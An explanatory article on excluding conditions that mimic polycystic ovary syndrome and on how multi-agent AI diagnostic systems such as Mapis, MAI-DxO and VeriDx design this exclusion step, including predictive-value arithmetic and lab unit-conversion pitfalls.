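# Ruling out mimic conditions in AI diagnosis: how a missed alternative becomes a confident wrong answer

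## What does it mean to rule out a mimic?

A clinician may make a diagnosis of exclusion only after ruling out other diseases that could explain the same findings. No single test proves immune thrombocytopenia, in which the immune system destroys the body's own platelets, so doctors first look for drugs, infections and blood cancers that also lower the platelet count. Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis is lung scarring with no known cause, so doctors have to look for the known causes before diagnosing it. Polycystic ovary syndrome (PCOS), a hormonal and metabolic disorder, also requires doctors to rule out other conditions first. It is a convenient example because doing so usually takes only a few ordinary blood tests.

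The target diagnosis is the condition the clinician is about to confirm, here PCOS. A mimic is another disease that produces the same findings.

Software now does part of this work. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it read a patient's record and follow instructions in ordinary language. An agent is a language model given a role, instructions and sometimes tools within a larger system. A pipeline is a series of components in which later ones use the output of earlier ones. In a diagnostic pipeline, the exclusion step checks for mimics before the system confirms the target diagnosis. A verdict that no mimic was found is called a pass, and a pass is a missed mimic if the patient did have one.

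A mimic is a rival explanation for one patient's findings. *Mapis* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), which describes a multi-agent system for diagnosing PCOS, uses "confounders" for the diseases that the system has to exclude. But in epidemiology, a confounder is a factor that influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect, and so distorts the association between them. For example, smoking confounds a study of coffee and lung cancer if coffee drinkers smoke more than other people.

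PCOS was recently renamed polyendocrine metabolic ovarian syndrome (PMOS). In *Polyendocrine metabolic ovarian syndrome, the new name for polycystic ovary syndrome*, Teede, Bahri Khomami and colleagues (2026) estimate that it affects one woman in eight and explain that "polycystic" is misleading because the condition does not involve pathological ovarian cysts. The changeover will take three years and end with the 2028 edition of the international guideline, according to Endometriosis UK's *PCOS officially renamed to Polyendocrine Metabolic Ovarian Syndrome (PMOS)* (2026). Most existing literature uses the old name.

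### A patient who fits

Take a woman of 27 whose periods come about every two months. She has coarse dark hair on her chin and abdomen, and her testosterone is above the laboratory's normal range. The current rule for her case comes from Monash University's *International evidence-based guideline for the assessment and management of polycystic ovary syndrome* (2023). An adult has PCOS if she shows at least two of three features, and if her clinician has excluded other causes of them:

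- an excess of androgens (the hormone group that includes testosterone), visible on the body or measured in the blood;
- ovulatory dysfunction, which usually shows as irregular cycles: from three years after the first period, cycles shorter than 21 days or longer than 35, or fewer than eight a year;
- polycystic ovaries on ultrasound, or a raised level of anti-Müllerian hormone, which ovarian follicles produce.

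She has the first two, which is enough under the guideline, so she needs neither the ultrasound nor the hormone test. An ultrasound would not separate PCOS from its closest mimic, since women with that disease can also have polycystic-looking ovaries. The only remaining requirement is the exclusion clause, and clinicians may treat the resulting diagnosis as lifelong. To rule out mimics, the guideline panel recommends three laboratory indicators, meaning test results that help rule a mimic in or out: 17-hydroxyprogesterone, thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH) and prolactin.

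### The three routine mimics

The test for non-classic congenital adrenal hyperplasia (NCCAH) measures 17-hydroxyprogesterone. NCCAH is an inherited shortage of an enzyme, usually 21-hydroxylase, that the adrenal glands need to make cortisol. When the enzyme works poorly, the 17-hydroxyprogesterone it should have processed builds up, and the adrenal glands turn some of it into androgens. The non-classic form leaves 20–50% of the enzyme's activity intact, according to the position statement *Nonclassic congenital adrenal hyperplasia due to 21-hydroxylase deficiency in women* (2024). That is generally enough for a woman to reach adulthood with nothing worse than acne, unwanted hair and irregular periods, so her condition looks like PCOS.

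According to the position statement, 1–10% of women with androgen excess have NCCAH, depending on ethnicity. In the general population, estimates range from one in 1,000–2,000 among people the statement calls Anglo-Saxon to one in 100 among Ashkenazi Jews and some populations of the Middle East and the Indian subcontinent. These figures probably rest on incomplete detection. Livadas and Bothou (2019) wrote in *Management of the Female With Non-classical Congenital Adrenal Hyperplasia (NCCAH)* that the disease is usually diagnosed late or not at all, either because the patient has no symptoms or because doctors have given her another diagnosis.

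*Where are we in the diagnosis and treatment of hirsutism?*, a narrative review, cites a Turkish study that found a deficiency of a second enzyme, 11β-hydroxylase, in 6.5% of women with hirsutism (male-pattern hair growth). Clinicians test for this form by measuring a different substance, 11-deoxycortisol, so a normal 17-hydroxyprogesterone result is mainly evidence against the more common form.

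A woman whose nonclassic congenital adrenal hyperplasia (NCCAH) is mistaken for polycystic ovary syndrome (PCOS) may do tolerably well on PCOS treatment, but the missed diagnosis can do more serious harm to her children. Many women with NCCAH carry one mild and one severe variant of the responsible gene. If the father also carries a severe variant, a child can inherit the classic form of the disease, which can kill a newborn through salt loss. Couples who know the diagnosis can have genetic testing before pregnancy.

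Doctors test for thyroid disease by measuring TSH, the pituitary hormone that stimulates the thyroid. A high level usually means an underactive thyroid and a low level an overactive one, and either condition can disturb the menstrual cycle. *A Study on the Clinical and Hormonal Profile of Polycystic Ovarian Syndrome* found TSH above the normal range in 21 of 100 women with PCOS at one hospital. The sample is small, and mildly raised TSH is common in women generally, so this does not mean that a fifth of them were misdiagnosed. Missing a real thyroid deficiency leaves a woman with fatigue, reduced fertility and a higher risk of miscarriage, which a cheap daily tablet could largely prevent.

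High levels of prolactin, the hormone that drives milk production, suppress ovulation. The causes of this condition, hyperprolactinaemia, include certain drugs, an underactive thyroid and a prolactinoma, a usually benign pituitary tumour. Estimates of how often it occurs in PCOS vary widely. *Prolactin in Polycystic Ovary Syndrome*, a review, gives a range from 3% to 67%, with averages of 28% in studies before 2000 and 11.9% in later ones that used the modern criteria. Newer studies it cites still range from 11.6% to 37%.

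Part of the spread comes from how studies define high prolactin. *Metoclopramide Test in Hyperprolactinemic Women With Polycystic Ovarian Syndrome* followed up 179 women who met the PCOS criteria at a single referral centre. Fifty of them (27.9%) had at least one raised prolactin value, but only 21 (11.7%) had the two raised values that the study's definition required. Of those 21, five had a small prolactinoma, five had a form of prolactin that is mostly inactive, four had a drug-induced rise, one had an underactive thyroid, and six had no explanation. A raised value is therefore a reason to investigate further. It does not establish that prolactin is causing the patient's symptoms, and a woman can have both PCOS and another condition that raises prolactin.

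Goyal and Ganie (2018), in *Idiopathic Hyperprolactinemia Presenting as Polycystic Ovary Syndrome in Identical Twin Sisters*, describe 15-year-old twins who had the features of PCOS, with raised androgens, insulin and prolactin. The doctors gave one sister metformin, a standard PCOS drug that improves the body's response to insulin, and gave the other cabergoline, which lowers prolactin. Cabergoline brought both prolactin and androgens back to normal. Metformin made no significant difference, and the doctors then started the first sister on cabergoline as well. This is only one family, but the results suggest that high prolactin was causing the raised androgens, and they show how missing a mimic can leave a patient on a treatment that does not work when an effective one is available. If the cause is a tumour, missing it can do more harm, because a growing tumour can press on the optic nerves.

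Treatment can also make a missed mimic harder to find. The combined contraceptive pill is the first-line drug for irregular periods in PCOS. It produces regular bleeding in most women regardless of why they stopped ovulating, so it removes the symptom that might have prompted a second look.

### Mimics that clinicians test for only on suspicion

Monash University and its partners recommend further evaluation for three conditions only in women whose periods have stopped or whose features are more severe. The first is Cushing's disease, an excess of cortisol that leads to diabetes, high blood pressure, fractures and serious infections if untreated. The second is an androgen-producing tumour of the ovary or adrenal gland, which can be malignant. The third is hypogonadotropic hypogonadism, in which the brain fails to signal the ovaries to work. The resulting lack of oestrogen causes bone loss,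 and a missed diagnosis leaves the underlying cause, such as a pituitary tumour or severe undereating, untreated.

MDedge's *What is the best approach to the evaluation of hirsutism?* describes a protocol that used such triggers in a series of 873 women with androgen excess. Women with disturbed ovulation had TSH and prolactin tests. A 17-hydroxyprogesterone level above 2 ng/mL led to a repeat test or a stimulation test, in which the doctor injects a hormone that stimulates the adrenal glands and measures how far the level rises. Doctors scanned for tumours only if a woman had at least two testosterone readings above 250 ng/dL or showed signs such as virilisation, the development of male physical traits. They tested for Cushing's syndrome only if they suspected it clinically. They found an identifiable disorder of androgen excess in 7% of the women and classed the rest as having functional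 androgen excess, mainly PCOS.

That 7% depends on the triggers for testing. A woman with early Cushing's syndrome and no obvious signs would not have been tested for it, and would have counted among the 93%. The triggers are also less precise than the numbers make them look. The guideline panel warns that some androgen-secreting tumours raise androgens only mildly or moderately, which makes the speed of onset an important clue. Elhassan et al. (2018) reviewed hormone patterns because it was unclear how severe androgen excess must be to point away from PCOS.

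### What a normal result does to a probability

Suppose 1,000 women meet two of the three PCOS criteria and 40 of them actually have NCCAH. That 4% share is within the published range, but the counts below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Every woman has a 17-hydroxyprogesterone test and is also assessed by the reference standard, the test or judgement that evaluators treat as the truth. For NCCAH, this could be a stimulation test with genetic confirmation.

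| 17-hydroxyprogesterone | NCCAH present | NCCAH absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | 36 | 96 | 132 |
| Normal | 4 | 864 | 868 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with the disease whom the test flags (36 of 40, or 90%). Specificity is the share of women without the disease whom the test clears (864 of 960, also 90%). A doctor who already has a result needs to read the table by rows instead. The positive predictive value is the share of raised results that are right (36 of 132, or 27%). The negative predictive value is the share of normal results that are right (864 of 868, or 99.5%). The remaining risk, which is the probability that the mimic is present after a normal result, is 4 in 868, or about 0.5%.

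The likelihood ratio connects the two readings. For a normal result, it equals (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity, here 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or one ninth. Before the test, the odds of NCCAH were 40 to 960, or 1 to 24. Multiplying these odds by one ninth gives 1 to 216, which is the same 4 in 868. A normal result can greatly reduce the odds, but they would reach zero only if the test never missed a case.

Ruling out NCCAH needs high sensitivity because the danger lies in missing women who have it, the four in the table with NCCAH and a normal result. If sensitivity drops from 90% to 60%, their number rises from four to 16 and the remaining risk roughly quadruples, to 1.8%. If specificity drops from 90% to 80% instead, the remaining risk rises only from 0.46% to 0.52%. That drop also produces 96 more false alarms, which add expense and worry, but a second, more specific test can sort them out. This is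 why the series of 873 women used two stages, a low threshold first and then a stimulation test.

A prolactin threshold can be good at ruling in a tumour but poor at ruling one out. *Aetiologies of Hyperprolactinaemia* cites research in which a level above 85 ng/mL in women with PCOS indicated a pituitary adenoma (a benign tumour) with 100% specificity and 77% sensitivity. A woman above that level almost certainly needs a scan, but a lower result is much less informative because the threshold misses 23 of every 100 adenomas. In the metoclopramide study, all five prolactinomas had levels of 60 ng/mL or more, so a cut-off of 60 would have caught every one, though five tumours are far too few to set a threshold by.

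Negative predictive value makes any test for an uncommon disease look better than it is. An exclusion step that passed all 1,000 women without looking at a single result would be right about 960 of them, which gives a negative predictive value of 96% with a sensitivity of zero. The risk that remains after a pass also depends on how common the disease is in the population. The 90% test leaves a risk of about 0.1% where NCCAH affects 1% of the women and 1.2% where it affects 10%.

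The remaining risks also add up across diseases. If normal results left a 0.5% risk of each of the three routine mimics, a woman who passed all three tests would still have about a 1.5% chance of having at least one of them, and rarer conditions would add to that risk. If the test for a mimic is missing or unusable, there is no likelihood ratio to apply, so the probability stays where the history and examination left it. The status of that mimic should be "not assessed" rather than "ruled out".

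## How do AI systems carry out the exclusion step?

A diagnostic system can distinguish "not assessed" from "ruled out" only if its developers let the exclusion step output both. Mapis, the PCOS system from He and colleagues, is a useful example of such design choices because the paper gives the control logic line by line.

### From patient record to report in Mapis

Mapis starts with a patient's electronic health record, which can mix typed notes, laboratory values and ultrasound descriptions. A language model extracts the relevant facts and stores them as JSON, a text format of named fields and values, for the other agents to use. These agents also use a knowledge graph, a network of medical terms and their relations, which He and colleagues built from the 2023 guideline and expert consensus documents. When an agent sends a query, the system finds matching rules and thresholds in the graph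 and adds them to the agent's prompt.

A coordinator agent hands out the data and decides which agent runs next. In simplified form, the logic is:

```
cycles, signs = endocrine_agent(history, skin exam)

if cycles and signs:
    candidate = True
else:
    androgens = endocrine_agent(blood tests)
    if cycles and androgens:
        candidate = True
    else:
        ovaries = radiology_agent(ultrasound)
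        candidate = (cycles or signs or androgens) and ovaries

if candidate:
    result = exclusion_agent(record)
    if result.passed:
        diagnosis = "PCOS confirmed"
    else:
        diagnosis = "Alternative: " + result.cause
else:
    diagnosis = "PCOS excluded"

report = reporting_agent(all findings, diagnosis)
```

For the 27-year-old with irregular periods and coarse facial hair, the endocrine agent should return yes to both of its first questions, which makes her a candidate for PCOS. Mapis then skips the androgen results and the ultrasound, in line with the guideline, so the exclusion agent is the only check left before the system outputs "PCOS confirmed".

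The exclusion agent examines laboratory indicators for NCCAH, thyroid dysfunction and hyperprolactinaemia. A reporting agent then writes up the status of each criterion, the exclusion findings, and advice on follow-up and lifestyle. The paper is slightly inconsistent about when the final diagnosis is made. The algorithm sets the diagnosis before the reporting agent runs, but the reporting agent is described as applying the two-out-of-three rule to reach the final decision. If the description is right, a language model works out the diagnosis again after the exclusion step and could in principle reach a different answer.

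Calling the exclusion agent only for candidates saves computation. Mapis already averages 39.8 seconds per case, against 9.7 for a single agent, and uses about twice as many tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). The saving is reasonable if the only question is whether the patient has PCOS. But a woman whose periods have stopped because of a prolactinoma may have neither excess androgens nor polycystic ovaries. She then meets only one criterion, so Mapis correctly returns "PCOS excluded". The exclusion agent never examines her prolactin, even if her record contains a very high value that any doctor would want to follow up.

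### Only two possible results

The exclusion agent either passes the patient or names an alternative cause. By contrast, the endocrine agent's prompt, the only agent prompt that He and colleagues print, lets the agent answer "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain" for each criterion, with a short rationale. If the visible signs of excess androgens are ambiguous, the system moves on to the blood tests, and after those to the ultrasound.

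The exclusion step comes last and has no further evidence to draw on. If the record has no prolactin value, passing this step would confirm PCOS even though nobody has assessed hyperprolactinaemia. Failing it would require naming another cause, and there is no evidence to identify one.

The exclusion agent's prompt may include instructions for handling an absent test, but the paper does not include the prompt, so readers cannot check those instructions or the thresholds it contains. The prompt may well allow "Uncertain" too, because all the agents' prompts follow one template: a role, guideline rules, a task, and a fixed output format with a status and a rationale. But the algorithm has no rule for converting "Uncertain" into a pass or an alternative cause, which it would need. He and colleagues included only patients with complete records in their hospital data, so the problem of absent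 tests did not arise there.

A pass-or-fail result also works poorly when a patient has two conditions. If the exclusion agent treats any raised TSH as a failed check, a woman with the features of PCOS and a slightly high TSH gets "Alternative: thyroid dysfunction" instead of a PCOS diagnosis that may be right. If the agent passes her because the rise is mild, her thyroid result goes unmentioned unless the reporting agent includes it. A doctor could treat the thyroid first and see whether her cycles recover, but Mapis has no output that recommends reassessing her in three months.

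A stronger language model would not remove this limit. He et al. tested Mapis with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini 2.5 models, all well behind current models. But a newer model in the same position would still have to choose between the same two results.

### Mimics that are not on the list

The paper lists the mimics in three places, and the lists differ. The overview has congenital adrenal hyperplasia, thyroid disorders and hyperprolactinaemia. The description of the exclusion agent narrows the first of these to the non-classic form. A comment in the algorithm gives congenital adrenal hyperplasia and Cushing's syndrome as examples. All three lists use words like "such as" or "including", so they may be incomplete, and it is unclear whether Mapis checks for Cushing's. The guideline recommends investigating for Cushing's only in some women, and the algorithm shows no trigger for selecting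 them, so the guideline does not settle the question.

An exclusion step with a fixed list misses any mimic that isn't on the list, unless that disease also causes an abnormal result on one of the listed tests. In an invented example, 90 of 1,000 women have one of the three routine mimics, and ten others have Cushing's syndrome with normal results on all three routine tests. A perfect three-item step catches all 90 and passes the other 910, including all ten with Cushing's. The share of women with Cushing's therefore rises from 1.0% before the step to 1.1% among those who pass.

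The rise is small because the likelihood ratio is only 1.1. A woman with Cushing's is certain to pass, while the other 990 women pass with a probability of 900 ÷ 990, or about 0.91, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.91. A reassuring result would need a ratio well below 1. Passing makes the unlisted disease slightly more likely because the step has removed some of the competing explanations. Reading the three tests more accurately would not help the ten women with Cushing's, and an evaluation that draws all its mimics from the same list would not reveal the problem.

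Language models can describe Cushing's syndrome, and an exclusion agent could in principle name a cause that nobody had listed. But the paper has this agent analyse specific laboratory indicators, and the record will often lack a cortisol test because doctors order one only when they suspect the syndrome.

Testing for more mimics produces more false alarms. If each test has a specificity of 90% and the errors are independent, a woman with no mimic has a 27% chance of at least one false alarm from three tests and a 65% chance from ten. The right list of mimics also depends on where the system is used. A test for 11β-hydroxylase deficiency might be worthwhile in a clinic where the condition is as common as in the Turkish study of hirsutism, and a waste of money elsewhere.

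Another approach is to leave the list open. *HeartAgent* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a cardiology system in which one agent proposes diagnoses, a second specialist agent can add, revise or delete them, and a generalist agent suggests conditions from outside cardiology. In the paper's worked case, a 66-year-old woman with diabetes was losing large amounts of protein in her urine. The first agent's list left out diabetic nephropathy (kidney damage from diabetes), one of the experts' three reference diagnoses, and the generalist agent added it. The reviewing specialist agent also added severe aortic stenosis and constrictive pericarditis, but a later self-check removed both. An open list can include a disease that the system's developers never thought of, but it produces extra candidates to rule out and does not guarantee that any particular disease will come up.

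### Other designs

Other systems differ in when the check runs, what evidence it needs and what it may output. *Orchestrator Multi-Agent Clinical Decision Support System for Secondary Headache Diagnosis* (Wu, Garduno-Rapp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks for warning signs that a headache has a serious underlying cause, such as an infection or a tumour. AegisDx, described in *A safety-oriented hypothetico-deductive framework for AI-assisted differential diagnosis* (Ma, Giuffrè and colleagues, 2026), produces lists of possible diagnoses and is meant for emergency care. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which simulates a panel of doctors. *VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) describes a method for checking a model's reasoning about lung disease against a profile of each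 disease the model proposes. The last row of the table covers the oldest approach, a set of laboratory rules written as ordinary code.

| Design | When the check runs | Evidence it uses | What it can output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapis | After the patient meets two PCOS criteria | Laboratory indicators in the record | A pass or an alternative cause |
| Headache system | When an orchestrator agent selects a warning sign as relevant | Passages from the case description | Yes or no for each warning sign |
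| AegisDx | As a required part of building the list of diagnoses | The case, plus retrieved medical evidence | A list of diagnoses and next steps |
| MAI-DxO | During each round of the panel's debate | Answers and test results that the panel requests | A question, a test order or a final diagnosis |
| VeriDx | Whenever the model proposes a disease | Whatever that disease's profile requires | Satisfied, unresolved or violated, for each requirement |
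| Coded rules | Every time the program runs | Numbers in defined fields | Any status the programmer defines |

#### Warning signs and dangerous diseases

Wu and colleagues reviewed ten clinical guidelines and chose seven warning signs, or red flags, such as a stiff neck or a "thunderclap" headache that peaks within an hour. Each red flag has its own agent. The orchestrator reads the case description and selects which agents to run, and each one answers yes or no with supporting evidence. In the more detailed version, the thunderclap agent's prompt contains a definition, a list of phrases to look for and a rule for when to answer yes.

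Smaller language models sometimes failed to start an agent they had selected, so Wu and colleagues added a function in ordinary code that finds and starts any agents that have not run. This is a sensible fix for skipped calls, but it is less clear that it helps when the orchestrator misses a warning sign. In one passage, the function runs agents that the orchestrator had designated, while in another it works out from the case which agents should have run. With only seven agents, it would be simpler to run all of them on every patient.

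As in Mapis, the yes-or-no format does not distinguish an unrecorded finding from a normal one. The prompts instruct the agents to rely on the case description. If nobody recorded whether the patient's neck was stiff, the natural answer is no, the same answer as for a patient whose doctor examined the neck and found it normal.

AegisDx selects alternatives by how dangerous they are, using an explicit screen for "must-not-miss" conditions. Its components have defined roles and pass each other structured outputs. The system also uses verification gates and checks its reasoning against medical evidence. Ma and colleagues found that it placed at least one must-not-miss condition among its top three diagnoses more often than the same language model did alone. However, a list chosen by danger would not replace a list of mimics. For a woman with suspected PCOS, it would probably include an androgen-producing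 tumour but might leave out NCCAH, where the gravest risk is to her future children. Still, listing several diagnoses keeps the alternatives in front of the doctor, who is then less likely to assume they have been ruled out.

#### A panel with a dissenter

In MAI-DxO, a single language model plays five doctors. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses. Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that best separate the leading candidates. Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests and can veto expensive ones that are unlikely to help, and Dr. Checklist looks for inconsistencies and invalid test names. Dr. Challenger, who is mainly responsible for exclusion, looks for signs that the panel has fixed on an early impression, points out contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis. The panel then asks a question, orders tests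 or, if its certainty is above a threshold, commits to a diagnosis.

字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese article about the system, retells a case in which this worked. A patient had been falling and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own pursued nerve disease and ended with a vague explanation involving several factors. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with an earlier gastric bypass and a diet low in fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy. Open-ended challenge has a real advantage here, because a sensible fixed list for leg weakness probably wouldn't include scurvy.

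The panel is weak here because no rule requires it to check for any particular mimic. In a PCOS case, Dr. Challenger would probably ask about prolactin and 17-hydroxyprogesterone, but if the panel was certain enough, it could settle on PCOS without checking either. A mimic ranked fourth drops off the list used to choose tests. Exclusion tests also usually come back normal, so they can look like poor value to the role assigned to save money. This may not matter for PCOS, where the tests are cheap, but some exclusion tests are expensive.

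*Science* published the peer-reviewed study of MAI-DxO on 22 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reported that the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex published cases, compared with 36% for physicians with textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians without them. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported that the physicians were generalists working alone on cases that would normally go to specialists.

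The 83% measures the performance of the whole system, not Dr. Challenger's contribution. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that, according to the study's own data, much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, with the orchestration adding to it. In the earlier version, Nori and colleagues found that adding the panel to OpenAI's o3 model raised accuracy from 78.6% to 79.9% and cut the cost per case by more than two-thirds. A more expensive configuration of the panel reached 85.5%. Some of that gain may come from the challenging role, but it could equally come from better choice of tests or from combining several runs.

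#### Profiles and coded rules

The profiles in VeriDx are more structured. Cao and Chen drew them from 2,563 respiratory guidelines and reference documents, and physicians reviewed the profiles. Each one includes the important mimics, the critical tests and the conditions for settling on the diagnosis. When the model proposes a disease, the system matches its name to a profile and checks each requirement. If relevant information is absent, the system marks it as missing or unresolved, never as negative. It can also withhold a final diagnosis while a requirement is unresolved. That solves the problem of having only two results, but the profile does not require a check for any mimic it omits.

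Coded rules can make the same distinction with very little code. For prolactin, a program needs one line that returns "not assessed" if the field is empty, another that returns "needs follow-up" if the value is above the laboratory's limit, and a third for normal values. The same input always produces the same output, and a programmer can test the rule at every boundary. Cao and Chen trace the approach to MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s. They say such systems are easy to interpret and audit but handle timing, negation, subjective symptoms and context-dependent exceptions poorly.

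Both halves of that assessment apply to PCOS. The three routine tests produce numbers, and code should compare those numbers with thresholds. Deciding whether a number is misleading is harder. A note that the patient takes a drug known to raise prolactin may be in free text, where a language model can find it and a simple rule cannot. Mapis uses a language model for both tasks, although the threshold comparison does not need one.

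### The case for and against a separate step

The best argument for a separate exclusion step is that it forces a person or a system to consider other conditions. A model that only has to decide whether a patient has PCOS can find two criteria, answer yes and never consider her prolactin. This is premature closure, which means committing to a conclusion before the information supports it. It is hard to notice from the final answers because most women who meet the criteria do have PCOS. Cao and Chen make the general point that a model may reach the correct diagnosis and still leave a dangerous alternative unresolved. A separate step also records what it checked, and developers can test and update it without rebuilding the rest of the system. He and colleagues found that Mapis became less accurate when they removed this step.

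The main argument against relying on the exclusion step is that it inherits errors from every step before it. In the earlier example, the 17-hydroxyprogesterone test flagged 36 of the 40 women with NCCAH. If the model that converts the record into structured data loses or garbles 5% of those raised values, the sensitivity of the whole chain falls to 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%, and the expected number of missed women rises from four to about six. The exclusion agent could reason perfectly and still miss them, unless it went back to the original record.

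The agent's errors may also resemble those of the other agents. MAI-DxO uses one language model for all five of its simulated doctors, and He and colleagues report results for Mapis with one underlying model at a time. If the model misunderstands how a hormone behaves, giving it a new role does not supply the missing knowledge. A prompt to look for contradictions can bring out facts that the first prompt did not, but a second opinion from the same model is still less useful than an independent one.

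People may also trust the exclusion step too much. He and colleagues call the exclusion agent a "diagnostic safety gatekeeper", and a doctor who reads that a gatekeeper has already ruled out other causes has a reason not to check again. Suppose a clinic's doctors catch 90% of mimics without help and the software catches 85%. If both check every patient and their errors are independent, together they miss 1.5%. If the doctors stop checking and rely on the software, the clinic misses 15%, up from 10% before it bought the system.

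## What goes wrong when a laboratory value is misread?

Suppose the 27-year-old with irregular periods has NCCAH, and her doctor orders a 17-hydroxyprogesterone test. The laboratory sends the result to her record with a unit and a reference range, the interval that covers most healthy people's values. In a system like Mapis, a language model copies the number into a structured field, and the exclusion agent classifies it as normal or abnormal.

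Any of these steps can go wrong. Some errors make a healthy woman's result look abnormal, which usually leads to a repeat test. Errors that make an abnormal result look normal are worse, because the mimic condition is missed and nobody has a reason to look again.

### From blood sample to number

Adrenal hormone levels are highest in the early morning, so *Clinical Update on Congenital Adrenal Hyperplasia* recommends taking the sample before 9 a.m. A woman with NCCAH can test below the threshold in the afternoon.

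The menstrual cycle causes the opposite error. After ovulation, the corpus luteum (what is left of the follicle that released the egg) also makes 17-hydroxyprogesterone. According to *Non-Classical Congenital Adrenal Hyperplasia in Childhood*, the level then exceeds 2 ng/mL in half of healthy women. Doctors usually rule out NCCAH only below that level, so these women would be suspected of having it. Doctors therefore prefer a sample from the first days of the cycle, which is hard to arrange for a woman who has a period only every two months.

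The number also depends on the laboratory's method. *Screening for non-classic congenital adrenal hyperplasia in women* (Nakhleh, Saiegh and colleagues, 2023) studied 2,409 women referred by their doctors for a stimulation test at an Israeli health organisation. Its laboratory used a radioimmunoassay until March 2015 and then an enzyme-linked assay (ELISA). Both methods use antibodies to capture the hormone, but the ELISA read about 34% higher on average. The best cut-off for predicting NCCAH was 6.1 nmol/L with the old method and 8.2 nmol/L with the new one.

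A system that kept the radioimmunoassay cut-off after the switch to ELISA would have raised about 120 false alarms among the 782 ELISA patients without NCCAH, instead of about 60, without catching any more cases. The reverse mistake is more dangerous, because applying the ELISA cut-off to a radioimmunoassay result would rule out NCCAH in a woman at 7 nmol/L, even though she is above the correct cut-off for that method. An exclusion step that receives only a number and a unit cannot determine which cut-off applies.

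Even with the right cut-off, a result near it is uncertain. The radioimmunoassay's readings varied by about 12% from run to run. If a woman's true level is 6.5 nmol/L and the errors follow a normal distribution, about one reading in four will fall below 6. Some women with NCCAH also have true levels that are low, so interpreting the result more carefully would not identify them. The lowest level in the ELISA group was 2.1 nmol/L, and Nakhleh and colleagues cite studies suggesting that a cut-off of 6 nmol/L may miss 2–11% of adults with the disease.

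Medication can change hormone levels. Nakhleh and colleagues excluded 141 women who were taking oestrogen-containing contraceptives, hormone replacement therapy or glucocorticoids (drugs that act like cortisol), so their cut-offs may not hold for women on these drugs. Glucocorticoids suppress the pituitary signal that stimulates the adrenal glands. A woman with NCCAH who takes prednisone for asthma could therefore have a normal 17-hydroxyprogesterone level and be wrongly cleared of the condition.

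The contraceptive pill prevents ovulation, so *Clinical Update on Congenital Adrenal Hyperplasia* allows 17-hydroxyprogesterone testing on any day for women who take it. But the pill also lowers testosterone, which can hide the androgen excess that would have prompted the investigation. In tests for Cushing's syndrome, the pill tends to cause false positives. *Two‐day low‐dose dexamethasone suppression test more accurate than overnight 1‐mg* explains that oral contraceptives increase a protein that binds cortisol in the blood, which raises total cortisol.

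### A lost unit

Laboratories report 17-hydroxyprogesterone in at least three units. *Adrenal Venous Sampling Aids in Distinguishing 17-Hydroxyprogesterone Hypersecreting Adrenal Cortical Adenomas* gives the threshold for further testing as 6 nmol/L, or 2 ng/mL. *Genotype-refined 17OHP cut-offs diagnosing nonclassical CAH due to 21OH deficiency in children* writes the same level as 200 ng/dL. Nanograms measure mass and nanomoles count molecules, so converting between them requires the weight of the molecule. For 17-hydroxyprogesterone this is about 330 grams per mole, or 330 nanograms per nanomole:

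1 ng/mL = 1,000 ng/L ÷ 330 ng/nmol ≈ 3 nmol/L

Suppose the 27-year-old's result is 5 ng/mL, or about 15 nmol/L. The position statement *Nonclassic congenital adrenal hyperplasia due to 21-hydroxylase deficiency in women* recommends a stimulation test for any value between 2 and 10 ng/mL, so she should have one. But the unit was in a column heading, and the language model copied only the "5". The exclusion step treats the number as nmol/L, compares it with a threshold of 6 and rules out the condition without the test. The mistake is hard to spot in the final report because the digit and the comparison are both correct.

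The position statement also mentions a proposal to rule out NCCAH below 5.4 ng/mL, because stimulation tests are difficult to perform and not widely available. Under that rule, ruling out NCCAH at 5 ng/mL would be legitimate, but the lost unit would still cause it to be wrongly ruled out at 5.8 ng/mL.

This mix-up makes every value between 2 and 6 ng/mL look normal, and many real cases fall in that range. In Nakhleh and colleagues' radioimmunoassay group, half of the 74 women with NCCAH had levels of 16.6 nmol/L (about 5.5 ng/mL) or less. If the laboratory had reported every result in ng/mL and a system had read them all as nmol/L, at least half of these women would have been missed, reducing the test's sensitivity from 93% to 50% or less.

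Reading nmol/L as ng/mL does the opposite, tripling the apparent level and causing false alarms. Reading ng/dL as nmol/L is easier to notice because it inflates the level about 33 times. The same result of 5 ng/mL is 500 ng/dL, or about 15 nmol/L, and a level of 500 nmol/L would be extraordinary in a woman with mild symptoms. The threefold error is more dangerous because the wrong value is still believable.

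The other two routine tests are prolactin and TSH. Laboratories report prolactin in ng/mL or mIU/L, and 1 ng/mL is roughly 21 mIU/L. A prolactin level of 100 ng/mL strongly suggests a pituitary tumour, but 100 mIU/L is unremarkable, so someone who reads the number without its unit could miss a tumour. The two common units for TSH, mIU/L and µIU/mL, give the same number, so confusing them does no harm.

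The best evidence on how language models handle units comes from calculations, not from exclusion tests. *From Scores to Steps* (2025), which evaluates medical calculations step by step, treats unit errors as a separate category. In one example, a model puts a creatinine value of 134 µmol/L directly into a formula designed for mg/dL, when the correct input is about 1.5. Models can also convert in the wrong direction or misunderstand the label. Grading only the final answer would not show which error occurred.

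*Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026) tested small open models from the Qwen, Mistral and Phi families on clinical calculations. In the corrected runs, the models' remaining mistakes included invented unit conversions of the input values. A library of fixed calculators made no errors on the 440 cases it covered. The test used English and US conventions, and according to the paper, values in mmol/L instead of mg/dL could cause more conversion errors.

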